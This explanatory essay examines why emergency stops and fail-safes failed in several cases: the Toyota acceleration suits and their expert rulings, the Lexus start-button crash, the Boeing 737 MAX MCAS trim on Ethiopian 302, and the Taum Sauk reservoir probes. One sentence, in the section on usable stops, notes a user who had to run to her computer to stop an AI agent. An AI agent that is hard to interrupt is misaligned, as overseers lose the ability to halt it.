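In April 2009, Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in front of a school in Georgia. She testified that the car took off when she lifted her foot from the brake, and that braking did not slow it. The car crossed the school grounds, lost a front wheel hitting a pine tree, and struck a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She died in 2012 after giving two depositions, and her estate continued the case in a federal court in California.

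In October 2013, James Selna ruled on sixteen motions to exclude expert testimony in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products* (Selna, 2013). His main decisions on the software follow.

| Expert and opinion | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Muckenhirn and Barr: a "full-throttle bug" opened the throttle | Excluded | Testable, but nobody had tested it |
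| Muckenhirn: memory corruption can open the throttle from idle | Admitted | It built on Barr's admissible evidence about software bugs |
| Barr: task death can have unpredictable results | Admitted | He had reviewed and tested the code |
| Barr: the death of Task X in this crash | Excluded | It freezes the throttle, and this throttle was at idle |
| Barr: how the fail-safe may have missed the fault | Admitted | St. John may not have fully released the brake for long enough |
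| Koopman: the shared input block is a single point of failure | Admitted | It bears on whether the design was reasonable |
| Barr, Jones and Loudon: software caused the crash | Excluded | They could not identify a specific defect |
| Arora, for Toyota: all opinions | Admitted | He had the necessary training and experience |

The fourth ruling depended on the sequence of events. A stuck throttle can explain why a car fails to slow down, but not why it accelerates from a standstill.

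The full-throttle bug would have filled this gap. Carl Muckenhirn, a source-code expert for the plaintiff, had found conditions in the program's logic that would change the throttle target from about 6.5 degrees (idle) to 84 degrees (wide open). He agreed in his deposition that engineers could trigger the bug to test whether Toyota's fail-safe contained it. Nobody had done so, apparently because he found the bug too late.

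Koopman had not tested his theory either. Toyota objected that he had not inspected the car or tried to reproduce the fault, and that he would not say the fault had caused the crash. Selna admitted Koopman's opinion anyway, because Koopman had explained why intermittent software failures cannot be reproduced on demand. The judge did not think experts had to "test the untestable". The rule is reasonable, but oddly, it meant that the plaintiff lost the most specific explanation of how the throttle could have opened and kept the more general ones, which would be harder to disprove.

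Toyota then asked for summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. It pointed out that the plaintiff could not name a precise defect or show any physical trace of one. Selna ended the negligence and manufacturing-defect claims for other reasons, but he let the design-defect claim go to a jury.

Selna relied on Georgia law, which governed the case and does not require a plaintiff to specify the nature of a defect. He cited an older Georgia case about a tyre blowout that had destroyed the material the plaintiff needed to examine. The Georgia court had held that requiring direct proof in such a case would protect manufacturers whenever a defect destroyed the evidence of itself. That case concerned a manufacturing defect, and no Georgia court had clearly extended the rule to design defects. Selna predicted that Georgia's highest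 court would do so for software that kept no record of its failures.

The estate could therefore divide the proof among several witnesses. St. John's testimony, if jurors believed it, would establish that she had not pressed the accelerator, and hence that the car had malfunctioned. Barr, Muckenhirn and Koopman could explain how the software might malfunction and why the fail-safes might not act. Other experts could describe safer designs, including a brake override that compares the brake with the throttle itself. The jury would have to connect this testimony, because no expert could tell it what had caused the crash. Toyota's neurologist likewise could testify that St. John's medical condition might have affected her driving, but not that it caused the collision.

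The weakest part of this chain was its dependence on one driver's account. St. John's words left it unclear whether she had pumped the brake or held it down, which mattered for the fail-safe. One of the estate's experts also offered a rival mechanical explanation, that corrosion had made the throttle valve stick. In Bookout, by contrast, the plaintiffs had tried to eliminate mechanical causes. Selna acknowledged that the lack of an identified defect made much of the expert evidence vulnerable in cross-examination. He ruled that a reasonable jury could accept the inference, without endorsing it as correct.

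### Johnson v. Ford: a gap between possibility and proof

Koopman and another expert from the St. John case, Marthinus van Schoor, later testified against Ford. Nineteen vehicle owners claimed that Ford's electronic throttle, in models from 2004 to 2010, could not properly detect faulty pedal signals. They wanted compensation because, they argued, the defect made every such vehicle worth less, whether or not it had ever accelerated by itself. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of March 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia excluded all three of their main experts and ended the case.

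Ford's pedals had three position sensors. Koopman connected a device to the pedal wiring of a 2005 Mustang and a 2006 Fusion to replace the sensor signals with other voltages. When two or more voltages implied similar pedal positions, the throttle sometimes opened without triggering the fail-safe. He argued that wear or moisture could make two sensors fail in the same way and produce matching signals, a common-cause failure.

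The court objected that he had never shown a real sensor doing this. He had chosen voltages that Ford's system was designed to read as a pressed pedal, so the test was "an artificial demonstration that essentially mimicked intentional acceleration". A second series of tests raised the pedal's learned resting position, but to do this he had to inject and clear signals repeatedly in an order not known to occur on the road.

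Todd Hubing, an electrical engineer at Clemson University, had the same problem. He had designed his tests for pedals with two sensors, so he had to hold the third sensor in Ford's pedals at a fixed value. In some tests that value already corresponded to an open throttle, so one matching signal was enough to open it. When Ford's lawyers asked whether he had ever seen two sensors fault in the same range in real use, he eventually answered no. NASA had examined his theory in the Toyota study and found it possible in concept, but found no real-world evidence for it. Van Schoor had measured how sideways force on a pedal affected its sensors, but he could not explain how normal driving would produce such a force.

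The experts' results also did not match the complaints well. Nearly every plaintiff said the brakes failed to restrain the car, but they did restrain it in Koopman's tests. Some plaintiffs described a pedal moving up and down by itself, which suggests a mechanical fault. None of the tests reproduced this. The experts had not examined any of the plaintiffs' vehicles, and the lawyers conceded that they could not attribute any of the owners' incidents to the alleged defect.

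The plaintiffs replied that a transient fault leaves no evidence, as the St. John estate had successfully argued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia answered that this would shift the burden to Ford, which would have to prove that no fault had occurred. Even if some transient faults cannot be reproduced, the experts could have measured the voltages of worn sensors on a test bench.

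Koopman's method has some merit, because engineers who inject faults to see how a system responds have to choose those faults. His signals looked like a pressed pedal, and that was part of his complaint, because a system that relies on two matching sensors cannot distinguish such a fault from a driver's foot. But the owners had to prove a defect in millions of vehicles, so it mattered whether sensors ever fail in this way, and the tests did not settle that.

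### What the experts had tested in each case

| | Bookout | St. John | Johnson v. Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Source code; Camrys in which engineers had stopped tasks | Source code; braking force; a Camry with a sticking throttle | Injected voltages in sample Ford vehicles |
| Not tested | What would stop a task in normal driving | The full-throttle bug | Worn sensors; the plaintiffs' own vehicles |
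| Evidence from the incident | Skid marks and witnesses | The driver's depositions, witnesses and impact speed | General complaints |
| Result | Verdict for the plaintiffs, then a settlement | Design-defect claim could go to a jury | Judgment for Ford without a trial |

All three groups of experts tested what a fault would do more thoroughly than how it could arise. The Camry tests began with a task that had already stopped, and the Ford tests began with a false voltage. The Toyota plaintiffs had two advantages. Their experts had found defects in the actual code that could plausibly stop a task, whereas the Ford experts assumed how sensors would fail. The plaintiffs also had a particular crash and a driver who said she had braked, so a jury could use her testimony to infer what the tests had not shown.

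The courts also applied different law, which is another reason the difference in results doesn't show which company's throttle was safer. The West Virginia court followed *Nease v. Ford*, a 2017 appeals decision, under which an expert could not use problems that a manufacturer noted during design as a substitute for tests the expert had failed to do. The Oklahoma jury heard Barr's opinion on the cause itself, which the California judge had excluded in the same month.

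### The records that would have shown the cause

NASA found nothing in the car or in a mechanic's diagnostic tool that could capture what the software had been doing before an incident. The 2005 Camry's event data recorder stored no data from before a crash. Government rules required trouble codes for emission control, but not for failures of safety functions.

In the St. John case, the limited data stored by a recorder could not settle the dispute. It showed an impact speed of 44 to 48 mph, and the estate's reconstruction expert calculated that the car could have reached at most 51 mph. He attributed the difference to either braking or a throttle that was not fully open. A driver who mistakenly pressed the accelerator almost to the floor could have produced the same impact speed.

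To tell whether the car or the driver caused the acceleration, investigators need the positions of both pedals, the throttle command and the actual throttle angle, all recorded on the same clock. An open throttle would point to the car if the accelerator was released and to the driver if it was pressed. But blaming the driver is safe only if the recorder has its own pedal sensor. If the recorder copies the reading from the control unit, a fault in the shared input block could make it record a false "pedal pressed", and a software failure would look like the driver's mistake.

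The recorder must also take readings often enough to capture brief pedal movements. According to Barr's evidence in St. John, the driver had to release the brake completely for at least 208 milliseconds for the fail-safe to detect it. A recorder that takes one reading a second could miss such a release, but one reading every 50 milliseconds would capture it about four times.

Pedal and throttle data could show that the car did not respond correctly to its driver's inputs, but not why. To find the defect, investigators would also need a record of which tasks were running, which errors the operating system returned, and when a fail-safe acted or the processor restarted. This record has to be stored in memory that survives a restart, and a separate device has to write it, because a log kept by Task X would end when Task X stopped. If every task checked in with that device at regular intervals,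 a task's last check-in would show when it stopped.

Such records can also clear a manufacturer. Selna observed that if the Camry had recorded its own software failures, a record showing none would have supported Toyota. Because it did not, the lack of recorded failures was inconclusive. After the NASA study, the U.S. Department of Transportation said that NHTSA was considering a rule requiring event data recorders in all passenger vehicles. A recorder that stored only speed and pedal positions would help identify pedal errors, but it would not reveal a software task that had stopped running.

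## Stop controls that drivers and pilots could not use: the Lexus start button and the Boeing 737 MAX

The arguments about the Camry concerned protections that should have acted without the driver's help. Drivers and pilots also have their own stop controls, which can be useless even when every part works as designed. A Lexus that accelerated out of control near San Diego in August 2009 had a button that could stop its engine. In March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX used the right switches to stop the software from pushing the nose down, but the aircraft still crashed.

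### The crash on State Route 125

On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving his wife, daughter and brother-in-law on a freeway in a Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him that morning. His brother-in-law called 911 and said the accelerator was stuck, they were doing 120 mph and they had no brakes. The dispatcher asked whether they could turn the car off. He didn't answer, and kept repeating that they were approaching the intersection where the freeway ended. The Lexus hit another car there and then an embankment, and all four of its occupants died.

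In the crashed ES 350, sheriff's investigators found a rubber floor mat that Lexus had made for an SUV. Nobody had clipped it down, and the accelerator pedal had melted onto one corner. When they laid the same type of mat in another ES 350, the pedal caught on its edge every time they pressed it. This is good evidence for a trapped pedal, but the fire and impact had destroyed much of the other evidence, and Toyota's technicians could not retrieve any data from the event data recorder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report inconclusive on floor mat's role in fatal Toyota crash*, the investigators wrote that the mat "may have caused" the acceleration and that other causes "should not be ruled out". Toyota's later account, *Section 3. Recommitment to Quality*, treats the mat as the established cause.

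Whatever opened the throttle, Saylor had three obvious ways to stop the car: the brake, the start button and neutral gear.

### Three controls and a trapped pedal

NHTSA had tested all three on this model two years earlier, after complaints about floor mats. Its engineers trapped the pedal of a 2007 ES 350 and tried to regain control. The results appear in the file that opens with NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007).

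| Control | What it took with the pedal trapped | Why drivers had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | More than 150 pounds of force instead of 30; over 1,000 feet to stop instead of under 200 | Repeated presses used up the power assistance, and long braking overheated the brakes |
| Start button | Holding it down for three seconds | Most drivers did not know about the delay |
| Neutral | Finding the right slot in a gated shift pattern | The "N" label was closest to the gate for "Sport" mode |

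The open throttle that made the driver need the brake also took away most of the brake's strength. The brakes are assisted by a vacuum, which a petrol engine creates when a nearly closed throttle restricts its air supply. At full throttle the engine produces almost no vacuum, so it cannot replace what the driver uses up by pumping the pedal.

A brief press of the Lexus start button stops the engine when the car is parked, but the driver has to hold the button for three seconds when the car is moving. NHTSA concluded in 2007 that drivers who had tried the button in vain were apparently unaware of this difference. From ordinary use, they had learned to stop the engine with a brief press. The owner's manual mentioned the function only in general terms and left out the three seconds. IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars* noted after the San Diego crash that the instruction was not on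 the dashboard either.

The three-second hold keeps an elbow or a child's hand from stopping the engine unintentionally. Stopping it at speed can affect the power steering and brakes, and the manual for Saylor's own car, another Lexus, warned that it might cause an accident. But ISO's rule for factory machines requires an emergency stop to work with a single action in every operating mode, and the Lexus button worked differently when the car was moving, which is when an emergency was most likely.

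Another customer, Frank Bernard, borrowed the same car a few days before Saylor. He accelerated hard to merge in front of a truck, and when he lifted his foot, the car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 mph. He braked steadily and slowed to 50 or 60. He pushed the start button several times, but he did not know that he had to hold it, and the engine kept running. He braked harder, slowed to 25 to 30 mph, pulled onto the shoulder, shifted into neutral and stopped. Then he pulled the accelerator pedal free of the mat and drove on. He told the dealer's receptionist, but no one took the car out of service.

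Bernard's escape shows that a driver could stop this car, at least if the brakes were cool and the driver acted early. Saylor may have come close to stopping his. Witnesses saw a white Lexus moving along the shoulder at 25 to 45 mph, and one noticed that its hazard lights were on. Within about a minute, it passed them at 80 to over 100 mph. If the pedal was already stuck while the car was on the shoulder, the brakes were holding back an engine at full power until they overheated. The melted brake pads are consistent with this explanation, though nobody can confirm it.

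Nobody knows whether Saylor tried the button or neutral. His own car had a similar button and a manual that explained the three-second hold, but the sheriff's investigator thought it unlikely that he knew about the hold. He had enough time to use it, since the emergency call lasted 50 seconds. At the investigator's minimum speed estimate of 113 mph, the car would have travelled about 500 feet during a three-second hold. In a fatal crash in July 2007, a driver with the same problem reportedly covered about eight miles at over 100 mph, which takes nearly five minutes.

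The 2007 investigation ended with a recall of the mats and a letter to an estimated 750,000 registered owners explaining what to do if the throttle stuck. The start button did not change, and instructions sent to owners do little to help someone who borrows a car for the day.

### Brake-throttle override

A brake-throttle override removes the need for any special knowledge. It works in four steps:

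1. Sensors report that the driver is pressing the brake while the accelerator pedal is also down.
2. The engine software treats the brake as the driver's real intention and ignores the accelerator.
3. The throttle closes to idle, so the engine stops pushing against the brakes.
4. The nearly closed throttle restores the vacuum, and the brakes regain their normal strength.

The Lexus ES 350 had no brake override, but its electronic stability control, which helps a skidding car stay on course, could briefly close the throttle whatever the position of the accelerator pedal. NHTSA's engineers saw that when a sharp manoeuvre triggered this system, the vacuum that assists the brakes quickly returned and the brakes became much stronger. The throttle opened again when the manoeuvre ended. The car could therefore already close its throttle against a trapped pedal, and lacked only a rule for doing so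 when the driver braked.

After the crash, Toyota added override software to some existing cars. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *Response by Toyota and NHTSA to Incidents of Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2010), subcommittee chairman Bart Stupak asked what Toyota would do for owners whose cars could not receive the upgrade.

An override suits a trapped pedal because the software is still working and has only received a misleading input. It is much less useful against the software faults that experts alleged in Toyota's throttle, because the same software has to carry out the override.

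### The Uno trial

The Uno case, which Toyota won in 2013, began when another car struck Mrs Uno's 2006 Camry. The Camry then travelled about half a mile in roughly 35 seconds and hit a tree at 54 mph, killing her. Her family's lawyers argued that the first collision had wedged her foot behind the brake pedal and partly on the accelerator. They said she had tried to brake, and that an override would have cut the engine's power when she did.

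Toyota's lawyer, Vincent Galvin, disputed both parts of this argument in his opening statement (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings*, 2013). He told the jury that nothing in the footwell could hold a foot in that position and that Uno had pressed the accelerator for 13 seconds before hitting the first pole. He also said an override would not have helped. By his description, it works only if the accelerator is jammed and still, and if the driver holds the brake down instead of pumping it.

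The verdict is weak evidence about the value of an override, because jurors who did not believe that the foot was stuck did not need to decide what an override would have done. Galvin's description of its limits is more useful, even though he was an advocate. NHTSA found in 2007 that some drivers with a trapped pedal pressed the brake several times. If an override cancels itself whenever the driver releases the brake, it helps these drivers only during each press.

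### The rules that NHTSA proposed

In April 2012 NHTSA proposed to require an override in all light vehicles with electronic throttles, so that a driver could stop with a normal press of the brake, "without extraordinary driver actions". The proposal would also have updated an older rule that the throttle must return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or part of the control system becomes disconnected.

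The proposal drew 37 comments. Manufacturers wanted clearer test conditions and strongly opposed the return-to-idle requirements for electronic throttles. Some drivers objected that an override would interfere with manoeuvres that deliberately use both pedals, such as "heel-and-toe" gear changes. Others thought an override was the wrong remedy, arguing either that braking hard enough would stop any car or that the real cause was electronic.

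NHTSA withdrew both parts in May 2019 and explained why in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019). Manufacturers had voluntarily fitted overrides to all light vehicles of the 2018 model year, and the agency did not expect them to stop. It considered the return-to-idle rule unworkable for now because throttle software had become so integrated with a car's other electronics that regulators could not test it separately. It also doubted that disconnection, the only failure the old rule covered, was the most important one in an electronic system.

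The reasoning on overrides is sound as far as it goes, since a rule that everyone already follows changes little. But having an override does not ensure that it works well. As Insurance Journal (2019) pointed out, withdrawing the rule left these systems with no required braking distance. Manufacturers can also decide how their overrides respond when a driver pumps the brake.

In December 2011, NHTSA also proposed a rule for keyless ignition that would have let drivers stop the engine of a moving car by holding the button for half a second. Ten years later it had still not adopted the rule.

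In late June 2026, the agency proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that only an automated system can drive (Cannon, 2026, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). Vehicles that a human can also drive would still need them.

### How the 737 MAX changed the effect of pulling back

Pilots of a Boeing 737 can raise or lower its nose in two ways. They can push or pull the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. They can also adjust, or trim, the stabiliser, the larger horizontal surface that holds the elevators and sets the balance around which they work. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* lists three ways to move the stabiliser: automatic commands, electric switches on the control columns, and wheels that the pilots turn by hand. If the stabiliser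 is far enough out of position, a pilot may not be able to overcome it by pulling on the column.

On earlier 737s, the control column was also a stop control. If automatic trim pushed the nose down and the pilot pulled back, switches linked to the column interrupted the trim. Pilots did not have to diagnose anything first, because pulling back is the natural reaction to a dropping nose.

The MAX had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The pilot is normally already pulling back at that point, so a cutout triggered by pulling would have disabled MCAS just when Boeing wanted it to act. MCAS therefore bypassed the cutout. Pulling still moved the elevators, but it no longer stopped the trim.

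MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. One faulty sensor could activate it while the aircraft was flying normally. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces findings that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and deal with it using the column, the electric trim switches and an existing checklist for runaway trim.

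The two remaining electrical stops also had weaknesses. The trim switches on the column overrode MCAS while a pilot used them, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot let go. An emergency stop on a factory machine, by contrast, stays engaged until someone resets it. The cutout switches on the centre console did have a lasting effect, but they disconnected the trim motor from all electrical commands, including those from the pilots' own switches, so the pilots had to do all further trimming by hand. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic commands.

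### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board, less than five months after a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia following repeated MCAS activations. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders and gives times in Coordinated Universal Time.

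At 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading became false. It soon reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor never showed more than 15.3. The captain's column began to shake, which warns that the wing is about to lose lift, and kept shaking until almost the end of the flight. The false reading also caused errors in the airspeed and altitude on his display. MCAS did not activate yet because the flaps were still extended.

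Shortly before 05:40:10, with the flaps in and the autopilot off, MCAS activated for nine seconds. It moved the stabiliser to 2.1 units, on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower settings push the nose down. The setting for take-off had been 5.6. The captain pulled on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force and used the electric switches to trim the nose up. At 05:40:22, five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again, and a ground-proximity warning sounded.

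The crew moved the cutout switches at about 05:40:37, less than a minute after MCAS first activated. When MCAS issued a third command at 05:40:43, the stabiliser did not move. The switches had stopped the faulty function, but the emergency was not over.

But the stabiliser had stopped in a dangerous position. It was at about 2.3 units and then drifted to 2.1, for reasons that AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)* called unclear. The pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up, and they could now correct the trim only with the hand wheel. According to AeroInside's voice-recorder times, both were straining to turn it from about 05:41:09. At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working, and the first officer said it was not.

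The wheel turns the stabiliser through cables and a long screw. Air pressing on the tail resists that movement with a force that rises with the square of the speed, so the load at 350 knots is almost twice the load at 250. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was getting faster. Pulling on the column made the wheel even harder to turn, because the raised elevators added to the load on the screw. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn but let the nose drop, and at their chosen altitude of 14,000 feet the pilots were only about 6,300 feet above the airport.

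After more than two and a half minutes, the recorder shows electric trim inputs again. These could work only with the power restored, so one of the pilots must have moved the cutout switches back, which also reconnected MCAS. The inputs were brief and appear to have raised the stabiliser by only about 0.2 units, to 2.3.

At 05:43:21, about five seconds after the last input, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. Within seconds the nose fell from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. The pilots pulled with up to 110 pounds of force, but the dive steepened past 40 degrees. The recorders stopped at about 05:43:44, 23 seconds after MCAS activated, and no one survived the crash.

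### What the investigators disagreed about

The Ethiopian investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and the system's reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. AirInsight quotes their finding that the control forces were "physically unmanageable by both flight crew members".

American and French investigators accepted the role of MCAS but thought the Ethiopian report left out too much about the crew. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told pilots to counter the nose-down trim with the electric trim switches first and then, if necessary, to cut power to the electric trim and turn the trim wheel by hand. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the crew knew this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that a crew following the procedure would have used electric trim to reduce the control forces, according to Aviation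 Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On this account, the pilots used the right switches to cut the power but did so too early, before they had brought the stabiliser back to a safe position.

The crew also left the autothrottle connected, so the engines stayed at take-off thrust, which contributed to the speed that made the wheel so hard to turn. According to Aviation Week, failures in the aircraft's systems were partly responsible for the high thrust. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, criticised the lack of a thorough analysis of the crew's actions early in the flight, including how their training and experience might explain them.

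These positions conflict less than they seem to. The NTSB is right that the electric trim was strong enough to undo what MCAS had done, since the captain had already used it to move the stabiliser upwards. But the crew had to do the steps in the right order while close to the ground, with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings. The first officer had 361 total flying hours. The procedure is a weak reason to assume that pilots will cope, because doing the steps in the wrong order, or too briefly, leaves the aircraft in a worse position.

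### Three conditions for a usable stop

A stop control helps only if its operator recognises the need for it, knows how to use it, and can do so in the conditions the failure has created. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of drivers with a trapped pedal realise in time that they must shut off the engine, that 30% of those know to hold the button for three seconds, and that 95% of those manage it. The button would then help 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 26% of drivers. If a brief press worked, and 90% of the drivers who realised they must shut off the engine tried it with the same 95% success rate, the figure would be about 77%. This would require no change to the electronics that cut the engine.

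The problem in the Lexus was easy to recognize, and even a passenger could say what was wrong. Recognizing the problem in the 737 was harder because the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also produced a false stall warning and false speed readings. The pilots had to identify the trim problem among alarms that indicated other problems, although they did so within a minute.

In an emergency, people easily forget a stop action that differs from their habitual one. Lexus drivers pressed the start button briefly because that worked in a parked car. On earlier 737s, pulling the column had stopped unwanted trim, but Boeing removed that effect for MCAS and left the column itself unchanged. Overrides that respond to braking avoid this problem because people brake in an emergency without instruction.

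The third condition is the easiest to overlook in testing. In a parked Lexus, the brake feels strong and the button works at once, but the open throttle weakened the brake. A pilot can turn the 737 MAX's trim wheel at low speed, but high speed and the badly placed stabiliser made it too heavy. These are common-cause failures, and one of the protections they affect is a person's ability to act. Engineers can find them only by testing the stop with the failure present, as NHTSA did when it trapped the accelerator pedal. The condition also applies to software, where the obstacle may be distance instead of force. One user of an AI agent had to run to her computer to stop it.

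## The Taum Sauk reservoir: a backup shutdown altered until it could not act

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and letting it run back down through turbines when people need electricity. In 2005 the upper reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so the pumps had to stop before it overflowed. Two automatic systems could stop them, but on 14 December neither stopped the last pump in time. Water ran over the wall and washed away part of the embankment, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) put the peak flow at about 273,000 cubic feet a second. The flood destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent and injured a family of five.

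The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant, sent its own staff and convened an independent panel of three engineers, who reported in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006). The owner, AmerenUE, commissioned *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis* from Paul C. Rizzo Associates, for which Siemens examined the instruments and controls. In 2007 the Missouri Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, took testimony from the people involved. Unlike the Toyota experts, these investigators had a log of the system's readings up to the failure and could test the surviving parts.

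### Two ways to stop the pumps

AmerenUE replaced all the upper reservoir's level instruments in autumn 2004, while contractors were lining the reservoir with plastic sheeting to reduce leaks. The new level control used three pressure sensors near the bottom, about 1,500 feet above sea level, to measure the depth of the water above them. A programmable controller, a small industrial computer, averaged the three results and shut down the pumps one after the other, stopping the last when the surface reached 1,596 feet.

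The backup worked differently, using two metal probes, called Hi and Hi-Hi, that hung near the top of the wall at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet. When water touched a probe, it completed an electrical circuit and operated a relay. Either relay could stop the pumps.

The two systems sensed the water independently, but their stop signals passed through shared software. The firm RIZZO wrote that both ran through the same programmable controller and that nothing else would stop the pumps if it failed. FERC's *Event Chronology* lists the two probes in the programs of two different controllers, which suggests slightly more separation. Siemens found no hardware failure in the controllers or the network, so the shared equipment did not break down that morning. But because the backup was partly a program, one person could change it in an afternoon.

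### A missing foot of margin

The top of the reservoir's wall originally stood at 1,599 feet. The rock embankment beneath it settled unevenly over four decades, and a survey on 6 November 2004 found the lowest section, panel 72, at 1,596.99 feet. The old gauge on the wall had also sunk by about a foot, so when operators read 1,596 feet on it, the water was at 1,595, two feet below the lowest panel.

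The new instruments showed true elevations, but AmerenUE kept 1,596 feet as the normal full level. From November 2004 it therefore filled the reservoir a foot higher than before, apparently without anyone deciding to. This halved the margin below the wall and put the surface of the full reservoir level with the Hi probe, so waves could touch a device meant only for emergencies.

On 30 November, 15 days after the reservoir returned to service, the Hi probe stopped a pump when the level reading was only 1,595.0 feet. AmerenUE had good reason to want fewer such stops, because the probes shut the pumps down abruptly, while the level control did so gradually. According to RIZZO, the abrupt stops put significant stress on the tunnels and could shorten the life of the equipment.

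Lowering the full level would have solved this. One pump moved at most 3,000 cubic feet a second and took about 15 minutes to raise a nearly full reservoir by a foot. The top foot therefore held at most about 62 acre-feet, or 1.4% of capacity. RIZZO argued in hindsight that AmerenUE should have adjusted the level control and left the probes alone. Over the following months, staff and contractors changed both systems, as the table shows.

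| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2004 | A probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps stopped | To prevent intermittent trips |
| Probably December 2004 | Probes raised to about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet | None in writing; an engineer later cited false alarms from waves |
| 15 February 2005 | Both probes, not either, had to be wet | Consistency with the low-water probes |
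| 16 September 2005 | The pump called Unit 2 no longer responded to any probe | None; a programming error |
| 27 September 2005 | One pressure sensor dropped from the average; 0.4 feet added to the result | One sensor disagreed with the others, and the water was visibly higher than the reading |
| 7 October 2005 | Last pump to stop at a reading of 1,594 feet instead of 1,596 | Loose pipes were making the sensors read low |

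### How the probes rose above the wall

Tony Zamberlan, a contractor who worked on the new controls, added the 60-second delay. The delay by itself did little harm, because in one minute a single pump raised the full reservoir by about 0.8 inches and two pumps by about 1.6 inches.

The new probe heights are harder to explain. Zamberlan wrote in an email on 2 December 2004 that he had been at the reservoir to raise the probes to 1,596.5 feet. A drawing issued eight days later gave their heights as 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet. According to FERC, neither he nor his firm could later explain these figures. Coloured tape on the probes' cables marked only two positions, about 18 inches apart, which is consistent with a single move from the original heights to the final ones. Leonard (2007) reported for the Associated Press that the Missouri commission's staff thought Zamberlan and Jeffry Scott, a manager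 at the plant, had made this move about a year before the collapse.

Zamberlan first changed the logic on another pair of probes, near the bottom of the reservoir, which stopped the generators when the water was too low. On 15 February 2005 he reprogrammed that pair so that both had to signal, which AmerenUE believed was meant to prevent false stops. He made the same change to the upper pair "for consistency sake", he later said. This was a poor reason, because a missed signal at the bottom could drain the reservoir or draw air into the intake, while one at the top could send the water down the mountain. The 60-second delay also already prevented most false stops from waves, which would rarely keep a probe wet for a whole minute.

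With the new logic, the pumps could not stop until the water reached the higher probe, which was now about eight inches above panel 72.

### How the pressure sensors came to read low

Bolts had anchored the old instruments to the concrete but would have pierced the new plastic liner. Installers therefore fastened the pipes that held the new sensors to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. The eye bolts in the design proved impractical, so the installers used turnbuckles (threaded connectors that can be tightened by hand) and did not lock them in place. Less than an inch of thread held several of them, and RIZZO estimated that as few as a dozen turns could undo one.

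Turbulence from the pumps probably shook the fastenings loose, and the pipes began to bow sideways. The sensors hung on cables fixed at the top of the wall, so the bending pipes pulled them upwards. A sensor raised four feet has four feet less water above it, so the controller calculates a water level four feet too low. The sensors all hung in the same bundle of pipes and rose together. Averaging their readings protected against one bad sensor, but not against this kind of common-cause failure.

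The water-level readings became erratic in early August 2005. On 25 September the remains of Hurricane Rita blew waves over the wall, and workers compared the sight to Niagara Falls. Two days later the plant superintendent looked over the wall from the top of his vehicle and found calm water within four inches of the top, although the controls showed the normal level of 1,596 feet. His staff removed one sensor from the average and added the 0.4-foot correction.

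In early October staff found the bent pipes and understood that the sensors were reading low, so they lowered the shutdown settings by two feet. But the pipes were still moving, so the error could change while the correction stayed the same. The materials for a proper repair were ready by 23 November, but the diver who was to install them might not have been available before the new year. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the September overflow or the loose pipes.

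RIZZO surmised that the company was willing to wait because it believed the probes would stop the pumps if the level control failed completely. But someone had checked the probes on 30 September and found them seven and four inches below the top of the wall. The engineer Thomas Pierie reported these distances in an email on 7 October and pointed out that the Hi probe should have detected the high water on 27 September. He offered to lower the probes, but recalled that their heights had been chosen to avoid nuisance trips. The measurements were correct where the probes hung, where the wall reached nearly 1,598 feet. But the wall was a foot lower at panel 72, so water would spill over there before it reached either probe.

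### The last pumping cycle

When the pumps were idle, a pressure gauge at the power station, far below the reservoir, gave a separate estimate of the water level. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December it read 1,595.9 feet, while the reservoir's own sensors read 1,591.7. Both pumps started again that evening. At about 11:20 p.m. the sensors' reading stopped rising for about 12 minutes, although the pumps should have added about two feet of water in that time. Hendron and colleagues concluded that the sensors had been rising as fast as the water.

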